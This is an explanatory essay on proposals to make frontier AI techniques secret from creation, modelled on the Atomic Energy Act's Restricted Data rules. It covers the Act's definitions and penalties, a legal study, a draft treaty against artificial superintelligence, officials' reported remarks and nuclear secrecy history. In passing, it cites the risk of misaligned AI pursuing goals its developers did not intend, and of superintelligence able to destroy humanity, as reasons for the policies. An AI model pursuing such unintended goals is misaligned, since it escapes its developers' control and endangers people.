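# Proposals for a law making frontier AI techniques secret from creation, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act

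## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret from creation

Information is born secret when the law treats it as classified from the moment anyone creates it, without any official decision. US law applies this rule only to atomic energy, and mainly to nuclear weapons. Congress introduced the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. The statutory term for this information is Restricted Data. A physicist who has no government job or funding and no access to secret papers can create Restricted Data by working out how part of a nuclear bomb functions.

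Some writers on AI policy have argued for or examined a similar law for frontier AI techniques. An AI technique is knowledge of how to build or train a model, such as an algorithm, a training recipe or an experimental finding. Frontier techniques are those behind the strongest models, and they come largely from frontier laboratories, the companies and institutes that develop these models. A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would make a new technique secret as soon as anyone worked it out, whether at a frontier laboratory or elsewhere. The practical effect would depend on parts of the Act that the phrase "born secret" doesn't cover, particularly those that determine who commits a crime and when.

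### Ordinary classification

Outside the nuclear field, national security information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. The president sets the rules by executive order, and a later president can replace them. *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets four conditions, all of which must hold. An official with written authority to classify must make the decision. The US government must own or control the information, or the information must have been produced by or for the government. The information must belong to one of eight categories, including military plans, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

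Several further rules in the order favour openness. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. When officials do classify something, they must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and at most 25, with narrow exceptions such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to restrain competition. The order's own sanctions, from reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, apply to government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees.

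Suppose a frontier laboratory, paying for its own research, finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. An official might well believe that publication would damage national security, and the subject fits the category of scientific and technological matters. But the official could not classify the finding, because the government does not own or control it and did not commission it. The official could classify it if the laboratory had done the same work under a defence contract. This gap is the main reason people who want to keep private AI research secret by law turn to the Atomic Energy Act, which the executive order does not affect.

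### The definition of Restricted Data

Section 11y of the current text, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of such material to produce energy. The definition therefore covers data about power reactors as well as bombs. The only exception is data that officials have "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under section 142.

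The rule of secrecy from creation rests on the word "all" in the definition of Restricted Data. The definition covers "all data" on subjects such as bomb design, so no official has to designate a fact about bomb design for it to be Restricted Data. The fact belongs to the category as soon as it exists and stays there until someone with the power to remove it does so. The definition applies regardless of who owns the data, who discovered it or where. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, writes that two features set Restricted Data apart: it needs no positive act of classification, and it need not belong to the government. He adds that information about other countries' nuclear programmes also seems to fall within the definition, since Congress had to write a special clause for removing it.

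The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the statute, which does not even state that Restricted Data is classified. Quist infers that status from section 142, reasoning that officials can declassify only what is already classified. He also points out that the arrangement limits officials as well as researchers. Officials can judge whether a fact meets the definition and release facts that do, but they cannot add new subjects to the definition. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the 1946 bill, defended it by arguing that the agency's power of withdrawal could only narrow the scope of the crime. An AI law with an equally fixed definition would give researchers the same protection, but Congress would have to amend it whenever the technology outgrew the wording.

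The definition's reach depends on how the Act defines the terms in it. "Design" covers blueprints and specifications, the information in them, and the research and development data pertinent to that information. "Research and development" includes theoretical analysis and experimentation, so a calculation that bears on how a weapon works can be Restricted Data even if no engineer has used it yet. But "atomic weapon" does not include a separable means of delivery, so the design of a missile that carries a warhead falls under ordinary classification.

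In practice the rule has been less absolute than its wording. Quist describes 1998 Energy Department regulations that require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes. An older exception, under rules from 1967 and 1972, let researchers work openly on most new methods of isotope separation until the work showed a reasonable potential for separating practical quantities of special nuclear material. Quist remarks that such information is classified in adolescence. A drafter who wanted AI research to stay open below some threshold of capability could cite this exception as a precedent, though the threshold for isotopes is a physical quantity and easier to state.

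### What the Act forbids, and to whom

Section 11y defines Restricted Data but imposes no duties. A person does not break the law by thinking of Restricted Data or writing it down, and Quist notes the odd result that someone could create it and then lack the clearance needed to keep it. Other sections impose the duties, which are very different for people inside the nuclear programme and people outside it.

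Section 141 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes it the policy of the Atomic Energy Commission to control the dissemination and declassification of Restricted Data so as to "assure the common defense and security". Congress created the Commission, a civilian agency, in 1946 and abolished it in 1974, and the Department of Energy now holds its authority over Restricted Data. The section gives the agency two principles to follow. It may not exchange Restricted Data with other nations except under the Act's procedure for international cooperation, and it should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information so that ideas and criticism circulate freely. The agency controls Restricted Data mainly through the people it employs, funds or licenses, who must pass a government background check and receive a security clearance before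 they can see it.

Section 142 governs declassification. The agency must keep the whole category under continuous review and, from time to time, declassify the data it determines can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". For data that relate primarily to the military use of weapons, the agency and the Department of Defense must decide jointly, and the president decides if they disagree. The two can also move such data into the ordinary classification system, where they are called Formerly Restricted Data but remain secret as defence information. Secrecy under the executive order runs out unless an official extends it, but Congress set no date by which Restricted Data must become public, so they stay secret unless an official declassifies them.

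The criminal provisions are in chapter 18 of the Act. The U.S. Code contains the current terms of sections 224 and 225, and of section 227, which covers a separate offence for insiders.

| Section of the Act | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and a fine of $100,000 |
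| 224(b) | Anyone communicates Restricted Data | Reason to believe that the data will serve either of those ends | Ten years in prison and a fine of $50,000 |
| 225 | Anyone acquires Restricted Data | The same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison and a fine of $100,000 |
| 227 | An insider communicates Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, or anyone conspires to communicate or receive it | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | A fine of $12,500 |

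Section 224 applies to anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", including a physicist who worked it out at home. If the physicist publishes it without intending to harm the country, a prosecutor must show under 224(b) that the physicist had reason to believe the data will be used to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The word "will" makes this harder to prove than "could" would. But "any foreign nation" includes allies, which makes the prosecutor's task easier, since a detail of weapon design published to the world is likely to help at least one country. A physicist who had neither the intent nor the reason to believe that the data would be used in these ways would commit no offence under section 224, even though it had been Restricted Data from the start.

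The offence of receiving Restricted Data, in section 225, is narrower because it has no counterpart to section 224(b). A person who reads a published article containing Restricted Data does not violate section 225 if they don't mean to hurt the United States or help another country.

Section 227 makes it an offence for insiders to disclose Restricted Data even if they expect no harm to follow. It applies to present and former employees of the agency, members of the armed forces, other federal employees, contractors, licensees, and the staff of contractors and licensees. They break the law by knowingly giving Restricted Data to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is unauthorised. The penalty is only a fine, though an insider who also has the state of mind described in section 224 faces prison under that section. Section 227's conspiracy wording is not limited to insiders. It covers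 an outsider who arranges to receive Restricted Data from an employee and, read literally, two outsiders who agree to publish what they have worked out together. The literal reading would extend the rule well beyond insiders, and a drafter who copied the section would do well to make clear whether it applies.

The two communication offences also differ in their mental elements. Section 227 requires that the accused knew, or had reason to believe, that the data were Restricted Data. Section 224 contains no such words, and its mental element concerns the harm. This matters little for papers from a government laboratory, because they carry markings. Privately created data have no markings because no official has looked at them, so their author has to apply the definition alone.

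Section 232 of the Act lets the government try to stop a disclosure before it happens. When the agency judges that someone is about to violate the Act, or a regulation or order under it, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction, and the court may grant one if the agency shows that this is so. An order forbidding publication is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In the period Quist covers, the government used this power in court against an unwilling private publisher once, in the 1979 case over *The Progressive* magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb.

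A court can grant an injunction under section 232 only against a coming violation, so the government must show that publishing an article would violate one of the Act's criminal sections, not just that the article contains Restricted Data. If the author is an outsider acting alone, that section will usually be 224(b), and the government must persuade a judge that the author has reason to believe the article will injure the United States or help another country.

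Under an AI law with the same structure, almost every contested case would depend on what the engineer had reason to believe about the method's later use, because engineers usually publish training methods for credit or commercial reasons and would rarely intend to injure the United States. To ban the publication of frontier techniques outright, Congress would have to do more than copy sections 224 and 232. It would have to extend something like section 227 to the whole public, which it did not do for the hydrogen bomb.

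### What changed between 1946 and 1954

The broad definition followed a failed attempt at a narrower one. Quist recounts that McMahon's first draft, of December 1945, restricted only "related technical information" and left basic scientific information free. Nobody could find a workable line between the two. One witness told the Senate committee that basic knowledge and practical know-how run into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, and members of Congress doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect atomic secrets. The law passed in August 1946 put nearly all atomic energy information into one category.

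The born secret rule applied to everyone, but it had little effect on private researchers at the time because there were hardly any. Under the 1946 Act, the government controlled the field from uranium mining to weapons production and owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so most nuclear knowledge came from people in government facilities who already had clearances. By contrast, frontier AI knowledge and most of the people who work on it are in the private sector, so a similar law would rely mainly on the kind of provisions for outsiders that were marginal in the 1946 Act.

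Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 largely to open atomic energy to private industry. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* lists among its purposes "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, as far as security and public health allow. It gave companies no express right to see Restricted Data for commercial purposes, so in April 1955 the Commission introduced access permits, which let a firm use Restricted Data on civilian applications in its own business. A new limited clearance let more employees see the less sensitive material. The government still kept title to all special nuclear material, a policy Congress dropped in 1964, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

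In 1954, Congress changed only a few words of the definition of Restricted Data. The 1946 text covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and Congress added their design. It also replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", which could include fuel for fusion, and "power" with "energy". Older cases and commentary may use earlier section numbers. The definition was at section 11r in 1954, and the injunction power was at section 230 until Congress renumbered it as 232 in 1956, according to the U.S. Code.

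The 1954 Act made a larger change to the test for releasing data. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Quist calls this a severe test, and it was, since almost any fact about a bomb could do some harm. The 1954 standard of "undue risk" lets officials accept some danger when the benefit justifies it, and the Commission went on to declassify a great deal. This phrase could matter most to researchers of all the wording an AI law might borrow, because when everything in a field starts out secret, the test for release determines how much stays secret.

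### Model weights and AI techniques

A trained model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produces. An AI technique is the knowledge of how to produce such numbers. The two need different laws, though in conversation people use "AI secrets" for either.

Model weights resemble a product. One developer makes a particular set and can lock up the file, so the natural legal tools are security requirements, laws against theft, export controls and licences for release. A rule that makes information secret from creation, whoever creates it, adds little for weights, because no other laboratory will independently arrive at the same billions of numbers and the government knows from the outset whom to regulate. Techniques are harder to contain. Two groups can find the same training method a month apart, an engineer can carry it to a new employer in memory, and a page of text can be enough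 to pass it on. A technique can also improve every model its holder trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weights file provides only one model. The Act's words "all data" suit these conditions, since officials cannot classify a discovery before they hear of it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study from two AI safety organisations, Mark and Scher (2025) make this division. They consider government approval for training and releasing models separately from the classification of research findings, for which they take the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They also see a constitutional difference, since they expect courts to treat algorithms as protected speech more readily than weights.

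Their version of classification differs from the nuclear one. Like the Act, it would reach research done outside government, but it would authorize certain agencies to classify particular forms of that research. Research would become secret only when an official classified it, so it would not be born secret in the strict sense, and a laboratory could publish until an agency acted.

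## What has been proposed for AI, and what it is meant to achieve

Nobody appears to have introduced a bill in Congress that would make AI techniques secret from creation. The idea comes from a reported conversation, a legal study and a draft treaty. Two investors say that a White House official told them the government could classify the mathematics behind AI. Mark and Scher's legal study treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would restrict the research itself in every country that joined. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, co-wrote both documents, so the written case comes from a small group of people. Only the treaty contains proposed legal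 provisions, and Congress could not simply copy them into a domestic secrecy law.

### What two investors say an official told them

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described his meetings with Biden administration officials in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, a December 2024 podcast interview with Bari Weiss. He said he told the officials that they could not restrict the mathematics of AI because it was already public. By his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and taken them away from the research community, and that it would do the same to the mathematics of AI if it decided it had to. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings took place in May 2024 and did much to persuade him to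 endorse Donald Trump.

Horowitz gave his own account in a February 2026 interview, *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG 2026). He says he told a White House official that regulating models amounts to outlawing mathematics. He says the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of that work was still classified. His account agrees with Andreessen's on the main point, and he presents it as something he heard himself. But it is weak corroboration, because he is Andreessen's business partner and shares his interest in light regulation.

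The interviewer asked Horowitz about "plans" to classify AI progress, but both men describe something weaker. Horowitz says an official claimed the power to do so, and he mentions no draft, agency or timetable. In Andreessen's version, the officials would use the power only if they later decided they needed to.

The official's history was roughly right, since the 1946 Act did put nearly all atomic energy information into one secret category. The claim about AI was more doubtful, because Mark and Scher find no standing authority to classify sensitive AI research. To classify a private laboratory's own work, the official would have needed Congress to pass a new law like the 1946 Act.

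Two people have publicly disputed Andreessen's picture of the administration, but neither addressed classification. Jake Sullivan, then Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that his conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. Sullivan recalled Andreessen urging him to think about the benefits of the world using American AI, and called this a fair point. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded to Andreessen's belief that the administration wanted a few large companies to work with the government and be safe from competition. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports that Altman told Weiss he didn't think this was true and that nobody had proposed anything like it when he was in the room.

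If Horowitz remembers it correctly, the conversation is evidence that at least one official had thought of the nuclear precedent, but poor evidence that the administration intended to act on it. Sullivan did tell Axios that AI, unlike atomic weapons, had developed outside government and without security clearances. He said people were still working out whether the new relationship with private companies would be one of regulation and support or "something more ambitious".

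### Mark and Scher's case for classifying research

Mark and Scher wrote their September 2025 study for lawmakers who want rules that survive a court challenge. They call research classification a sound policy but say they do not specifically endorse putting it ahead of other policies. Under their scheme, developers would need government approval to train and release a model, and researchers would publish sensitive findings only after the government had declassified them.

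Mark and Scher want techniques kept secret because approval rules alone cannot stop others from using a published method. A regulator can refuse to let a company release its model, but if the company has described how it trained the model, a group beyond the regulator's reach can train another. Better methods and cheaper computers also reduce the equipment such a group would need. They point out that a bomb-maker still has to find materials that are hardly ever for sale, while someone with a new AI technique may be able to start on an ordinary computer. This strengthens the case for secrecy but also makes it harder to enforce. They concede that the internet has already made research classification hard to enforce, and that extending it to AI would add to the difficulty.

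Their main historical example predates the Act. Before the United States had a bomb programme, the physicist Leo Szilard led colleagues in withholding papers that might help Nazi Germany. One unpublished result showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Secrecy may well have delayed Germany. But it was voluntary, and it worked because German scientists made an error that publication would have corrected, so it would have done little to slow a rival that measured correctly.

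Mark and Scher also suggest that the limited spread of nuclear weapons since 1945 may be an indirect success of the born secret rule. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. This is weaker evidence, because the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium could by itself explain the limited spread. AI has no equally scarce material, except perhaps advanced chips.

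Mark and Scher are clearer about the need for a statute than about its form. They think research classification would fall under the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance. They want the statute to exempt the agency from much of ordinary rulemaking, which can include two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days or more between them. Frontier techniques can change faster than that.

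Mark and Scher describe a scheme in which officials classify research, but when they discuss enforcement they write of AI research being born secret. Anyone drafting the law would have to choose between the two. Officials who classify findings one by one can adapt as the technology changes, but they must first learn of each finding. A born secret statute would avoid that delay, but it would cover only findings that Congress had described correctly years earlier. Either version would face a serious First Amendment challenge, which Mark and Scher regard as the largest legal obstacle.

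### Article VIII of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published a proposed treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the treaty defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps engineers count to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be allowed without it.

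Limits of this kind weaken as techniques improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a run of that size would need no approval. By their figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most that the treaty would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility, could complete it in about a week. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A single invention can also sharply reduce the computation needed. They cite a finding that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

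Article VIII is their answer. It restricts research, in machine learning or any other approach to AI, that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification of the treaty. The restricted research includes:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing resources needed to develop such systems;
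- distributed or decentralised training methods that would make it possible to develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed to evade the treaty's limits on computation;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The word "includes" leaves the list open. The article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

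A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort all restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Governments would monitor controlled research in their territory and open it to the division for review. They could not conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research, and would have to prevent everyone in their territory from conducting it. The article explicitly rules out funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing such research, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. The list is long so that if a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third, each government is responsible for the part that happens on its own territory.

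The division would also answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie, and it could change the definition of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work. Under Article III, the head of the coalition's technical body could make an urgent change immediately, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either government could therefore keep a new technique off the permanent list, even if the other thought it dangerous.

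Scher and colleagues cite the born secret rule as a precedent. Like that rule, Article VIII defines restricted research by subject, so a new finding can fall within it before any official has seen it. But the Atomic Energy Act lets a physicist work out a bomb design at home and penalizes communicating or acquiring the result, whereas Article VIII bans prohibited research itself. Article VIII also doesn't require secrecy for controlled research, since its ban on publishing covers only prohibited research. The division "classifies" research in the sense of sorting it into categories, not making it secret.

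The treaty also borrows from the way the nuclear system is run. In the notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues point out that private parties can create Restricted Data, by accident or on purpose, and conclude that someone must make everyday decisions about the boundary of restricted research. They compare the treaty's Research Controls division to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that they say does this for nuclear secrets. Article IX would require each country to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the boundary, penalises violations, and provides a secure way to report and contain inadvertent discoveries. A secure reporting channel would help with a problem in the Atomic Energy Act, under which a private physicist can create Restricted Data and then lack the clearance to keep it. Congress could adopt such a channel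 in domestic law without accepting the rest of the treaty.

Checking that nobody does prohibited work would be intrusive. The treaty suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where former AI researchers now work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They defend the agreement because they think the chance of human extinction is at least 10%, which they consider unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or who expects researchers to learn how to control such systems in time, has much less reason to accept Article VIII.

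### Proposals that resemble a born secret law

Zhang and Henderson also use the phrase "born secret", but they apply it to nuclear secrets that AI models could produce, not to AI techniques. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, they argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to such models. The Act covers weapon design data regardless of its origin, and the government argued in the *Progressive* case that an article could reveal a secret by combining facts that were each already public. A model that assembles public physics into working instructions for a bomb could do the same, so its output might be Restricted Data.

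Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer publishes a model's weights and users can extract the nuclear information from them, the weights, or the part that holds the information, may be born secret from the moment training put the information there. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters what users receive, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. Zhang and Henderson also think prosecutors could use a developer's own safety warnings against it. For instance, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that frontier models were getting substantially closer to posing real nuclear, chemical and biological risks, which might show that it had reason to believe its models could cause injury.

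That last step is the weakest. Section 224(b) requires reason to believe that the data *will* be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and a warning that models *might* become dangerous does not meet that standard. Zhang and Henderson rely on the *Progressive* case, where they read the judge as treating proof that the information could do harm as enough to establish the publisher's state of mind. They acknowledge that his ruling does not bind other courts.

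Even if Zhang and Henderson are right on every point, the secret would be the weapon design inside the model. The laboratory could still publish the training method, unless perhaps the method was specific enough to count as data about weapon design, as a recipe for training a model to simulate a warhead might. They also note that the Act has no clause preserving state authority, and that it may therefore displace state rules on nuclear risks from AI, such as those in SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. An AI secrecy law that did not address state authority would invite the same dispute over every state law on frontier models.

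Two bills from 2026 can also be confused with proposals for a born secret law. The ATOMIC Act concerns testing AI models for nuclear risk. Testing may show that a model can provide too much information about bombs, but it does not make the method of building the model secret. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill of September 2026 has penalties modeled on nuclear law, but it bans development. A born secret law would instead restrict sharing techniques, so a researcher could break it without building anything.

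### Keeping techniques from rivals, or slowing everyone

Mark and Scher recommend research classification to keep valuable intellectual property from rival governments, keep dangerous methods from malicious actors, and reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The first and last of these aims lead to different laws because they imply different rules for what an American laboratory should do with a secret it holds.

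Suppose again that a laboratory finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. If Congress wants the United States to stay ahead of China, the laboratory should use the method as soon as it can and keep it secret from foreigners. Congress might also want the government to share it with other American laboratories whose staff hold clearances. If Congress wants to slow dangerous development everywhere, the laboratory should not use the method at all. Under the draft treaty, the laboratory would report the discovery to a domestic agency, which would share the report with the Research Controls division, where China would have a representative.

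The aims also conflict over verification. Secrecy makes it harder for a rival to tell what American laboratories are doing, which is useful in a race, but an agreement to stop requires each side to see enough of the other's work to be confident that it has stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that the inspections they propose could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. A legislator whose purpose is to protect that lead would reject the agreement for these reasons.

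Declassification would also depend on the law's purpose. If the aim were to keep techniques from rivals, an agency applying the Act's test of "undue risk" would ask whether China already had a technique, and could release it if so. If the aim were to slow development, the agency would also have to consider whether release would speed up American companies, and might keep a technique secret long after China had it. If a statute copied the phrase "undue risk" without stating its purpose, officials would have to decide which aim to pursue.

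Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act restricts the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations until there are "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy. Congress could write a similar condition into an AI law. Secrecy would then protect the American lead until a treaty was in force, when inspection would replace it. The law would also have to specify what American laboratories were allowed to do in the meantime.

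The officials who served under Biden seem to have been concerned with rivals. Axios reports that they privately said they had calculated every move to keep China from winning, though Sullivan also wanted Trump to seek a global framework with Xi Jinping. A purely American law is better suited to keeping ahead of China than to slowing AI development everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Secrecy without a pause might extend the American lead, but American development would continue, and the danger Scher and colleagues fear most comes from superintelligence built by any country, including the United States.

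Keeping techniques from criminals and terrorists is compatible with both aims. Secrecy might achieve more against these groups than against a rival state, because they depend heavily on what others publish. A rival state has its own research programmes, and Axios expects it to use hacking and spying to obtain whatever those programmes fail to produce.

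## Whether secrecy would hold: AI techniques compared with weapon design

A rival state with capable laboratories will eventually find most techniques for itself, so a secrecy law can at best delay it. The length of the delay depends on how long rivals take to rediscover a technique and how often people who know it pass it on. Nuclear history is the usual source of evidence on both points, but parts of that evidence are weaker than people on either side assume.

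### The graphite measurement

The standard example of secrecy delaying a rival, which Mark and Scher take from Quist, is the measurement of carbon's neutron absorption that American scientists withheld in 1940. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong, which supposedly led Germany to switch from graphite to heavy water.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Bothe's error made little difference. The paper translates 13 documents on the German programme and simulates his experiment with modern nuclear data. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the programme, had calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if the graphite's absorption was no more than about 7.8 millibarns, the unit for the chance that a nucleus will absorb a neutron. Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest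 graphite that German industry made in quantity. The modern calculation gives 7.7, so a correct measurement would have shown the material to be barely usable. The figure for pure carbon is about 3.2, and traces of boron accounted for most of the difference.

The Germans found the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported it in April 1941, and an army review of February 1942 acknowledged the contamination but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, had stopped in January 1940, and steelmakers needed the coke Germany had. The Americans also came close to ruling out graphite. They succeeded in 1942 because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and the government commandeered a manufacturer's capacity to process it. Even the withheld figure was unreliable. Enrico Fermi and H.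 L. Anderson got 3.0 millibarns in April 1940, but Park and colleagues attributed the near-perfect match to errors in the experiment, and a repetition in 1942 gave 4.9.

If Park and colleagues are right, publication would have given German physicists a more accurate figure for graphite's neutron absorption, but not purer graphite. It might have sent them looking for impurities sooner, so secrecy may have delayed them by some months. American scientists also withheld a paper by the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner on making plutonium in a reactor, which is a more promising example of secrecy making a difference. Quist thinks the paper might have led Germany to a different and perhaps easier bomb material, though nobody can know whether German physicists would have acted on it.

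Wartime scientists also learned how much secrecy depends on everyone in a field taking part. Leo Szilard's first attempt to organise it, in 1939, failed partly because he could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research. Silence could also reveal that secret work was under way. In June 1940 Soviet physicists reported in an American journal that uranium occasionally splits by itself. According to the American physicist Herbert York, the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviet physicists that the United States had a big secret project.

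### Bomb designs from open sources

The Nth Country Experiment is the main evidence that secrecy about weapon design achieves little. The "Nth country" was whichever state would get the bomb next. In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could have unclassified computing and technical help, but could communicate with its supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions would not give anything away (National Security Archive, 2025).

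They chose the harder of the two basic designs, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three man-years of work, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, told them that its explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

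The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks people make too much of this. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that the government has blacked out every passage that would show whether the design worked. In the fragments that remain, two Livermore reviewers write that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the team's and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Documents in the Archive's 2025 collection are more favourable. A State Department notice called the design workable, and Frank told officials the experiment was a success, but neither gives technical details. The experiment is therefore good evidence that three able physicists could get close to a bomb design, but weaker evidence that a government could have relied on that design.

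Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos did not. The born secret rule applied to everything the three wrote. They received security clearances because whatever they designed would be Restricted Data. The Energy Department still withholds even the list of public works they read.

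In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a plutonium bomb on paper from public documents, basic physics and telephone calls to companies. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, the French and the Pakistanis asked for a copy, and Phillips refused. Dyson later said the design was too sketchy for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode, but that he was frightened by how easily a 20-year-old had collected the information. Dyson himself took the paper out of circulation, and no agency seized it, though Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified it.

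### Why the bomb stayed rare

Neither Phillips nor the Livermore team had any plutonium. An appendix to the Livermore report estimates that to produce 50 kilograms of it, a small country would need a 200-megawatt reactor, plants to process uranium and plutonium, and about $60 million at the prices of the time. Running these facilities would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. This supports the view that scarce material did more than the born secret rule to keep the bomb rare.

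Some of the knowledge was also hard to pass on. Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find the understanding behind them much harder to transfer. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and by working with others who have it. Other knowledge comes only from nuclear tests. The Livermore team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing one, and Wellerstein attributes American and Soviet confidence in their weapons to thousands of tests. Even a state that had read every secret document would therefore have had to do expensive and conspicuous work to get advanced weapons.

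### How AI techniques differ

The public literature on AI is much closer to the secret frontier than the literature on weapon design was in 1946. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many capability tests. It found that the best open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can study and modify, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Unlike the Act of 1946, an AI secrecy law could therefore withhold little more than the latest few months of progress.

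Another difference is that frontier laboratories sell their models to the public, while a bomb design has no customers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who see nothing comparable in nuclear weapons. Competitors learn from a release that something can be done, which is the advantage the Livermore team had over Los Alamos. They can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names a crackdown on distillation as one of the pressures on Chinese laboratories. A law that kept the training method secret but left the model on sale would not prevent distillation.

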